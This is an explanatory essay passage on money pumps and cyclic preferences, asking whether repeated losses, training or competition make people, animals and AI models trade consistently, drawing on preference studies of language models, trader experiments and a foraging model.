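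None of these studies gave a model goods and then had it make a series of trades. Buchanan and Foster asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no record of its earlier choices and couldn't anticipate later ones. They warn that someone could use a money pump to take wealth from a person whose model makes cyclic choices. In a single conversation, the model might detect the loop and refuse to continue. But if a company uses separate sessions of the same model to handle its purchases, a trader could make each trade with a different session, and no session would have a record of the whole loop.

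Stated preferences can also fail to predict what a model does when it isn't choosing between two labels. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews similar research and concludes that results depend on the prompt, model, version and domain, and don't show that a model has a stable utility function.

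### Does loss make agents more consistent?

Omohundro predicted that self-improving machines would remove inconsistencies that waste resources. The experiments with traders support a similar prediction for people, at least when the losses are repeated and easy to see. Training could have the same effect on AI systems. If developers reward a model for the money it earns, a version that pays for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with will score lower than one that avoids those trades.

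The finding that larger models have fewer cycles is consistent with such pressure but doesn't show that losses caused the improvement. Larger models may simply be better at giving similar answers to similar questions.

Developers can also train for particular preferences directly. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have two different attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched both targets. But not all training pushes towards a consistent ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes methods that allow for cyclic preferences, including cycles that come from combining many people's preferences.

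Money pumps also put only limited pressure on agents. An agent that has lost money in a loop can protect itself by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices. It may then miss good trades, as Ben did, but a money pump gives it no reason to narrow the gap. Only something that also penalises missed gains, such as competition with more profitable agents, would push it to pass the dominance test.

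An inconsistent agent may not see its loss as a reason to change. Suppose it values an apple the same as $1 and also the same as $2. It sells an apple for $1, buys one for $2, and ends up a dollar poorer. It could conclude that one of its rates is wrong. But it considered each trade fair, so it could instead conclude that losing the dollar doesn't matter. Its preference for more money conflicts with its exchange rates, and the conflict doesn't determine which should change.

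People in the experiments mostly changed their prices, but an unfamiliar kind of agent might not. Outside pressure to change is more dependable, because a developer who wants a profitable trading system can retrain or replace one that loses money, even if the system would not change its prices on its own.

The pressure to trade consistently also depends on how often anyone exploits the inconsistency and how much they can take. The shoppers' possible losses were small, and a trader would have had to find a way to collect that money. Echenique and colleagues take no position on whether exploitation drives inconsistent people out of markets.

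Becoming consistent also takes effort. The 26 shopping periods allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ cycles, too many to check one by one. Fast methods can show whether any cycle exists, but they don't give the full range of possible losses, and they need a record of prices and choices. A person also may not know how she would trade some pairs of goods until she faces the choice.

Arkes and colleagues argue that inconsistency can sometimes be beneficial. They cite an experiment with over 800 participants in which people who violated expected utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average, even after the researchers accounted for their attitudes to risk. This counts against assuming that inconsistent people always do worse, though it doesn't show that the inconsistency caused the higher earnings.

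They also describe a model of an animal choosing where to feed in winter, when it could starve or be eaten. At some levels of energy reserves, its best choices form a cycle in which it prefers site B to A, C to B, and A to C. These choices give the animal its best chance of survival, so they aren't wasteful if we measure waste by lost survival. The animal would be more likely to die if it had to rank the three sites in a fixed order.
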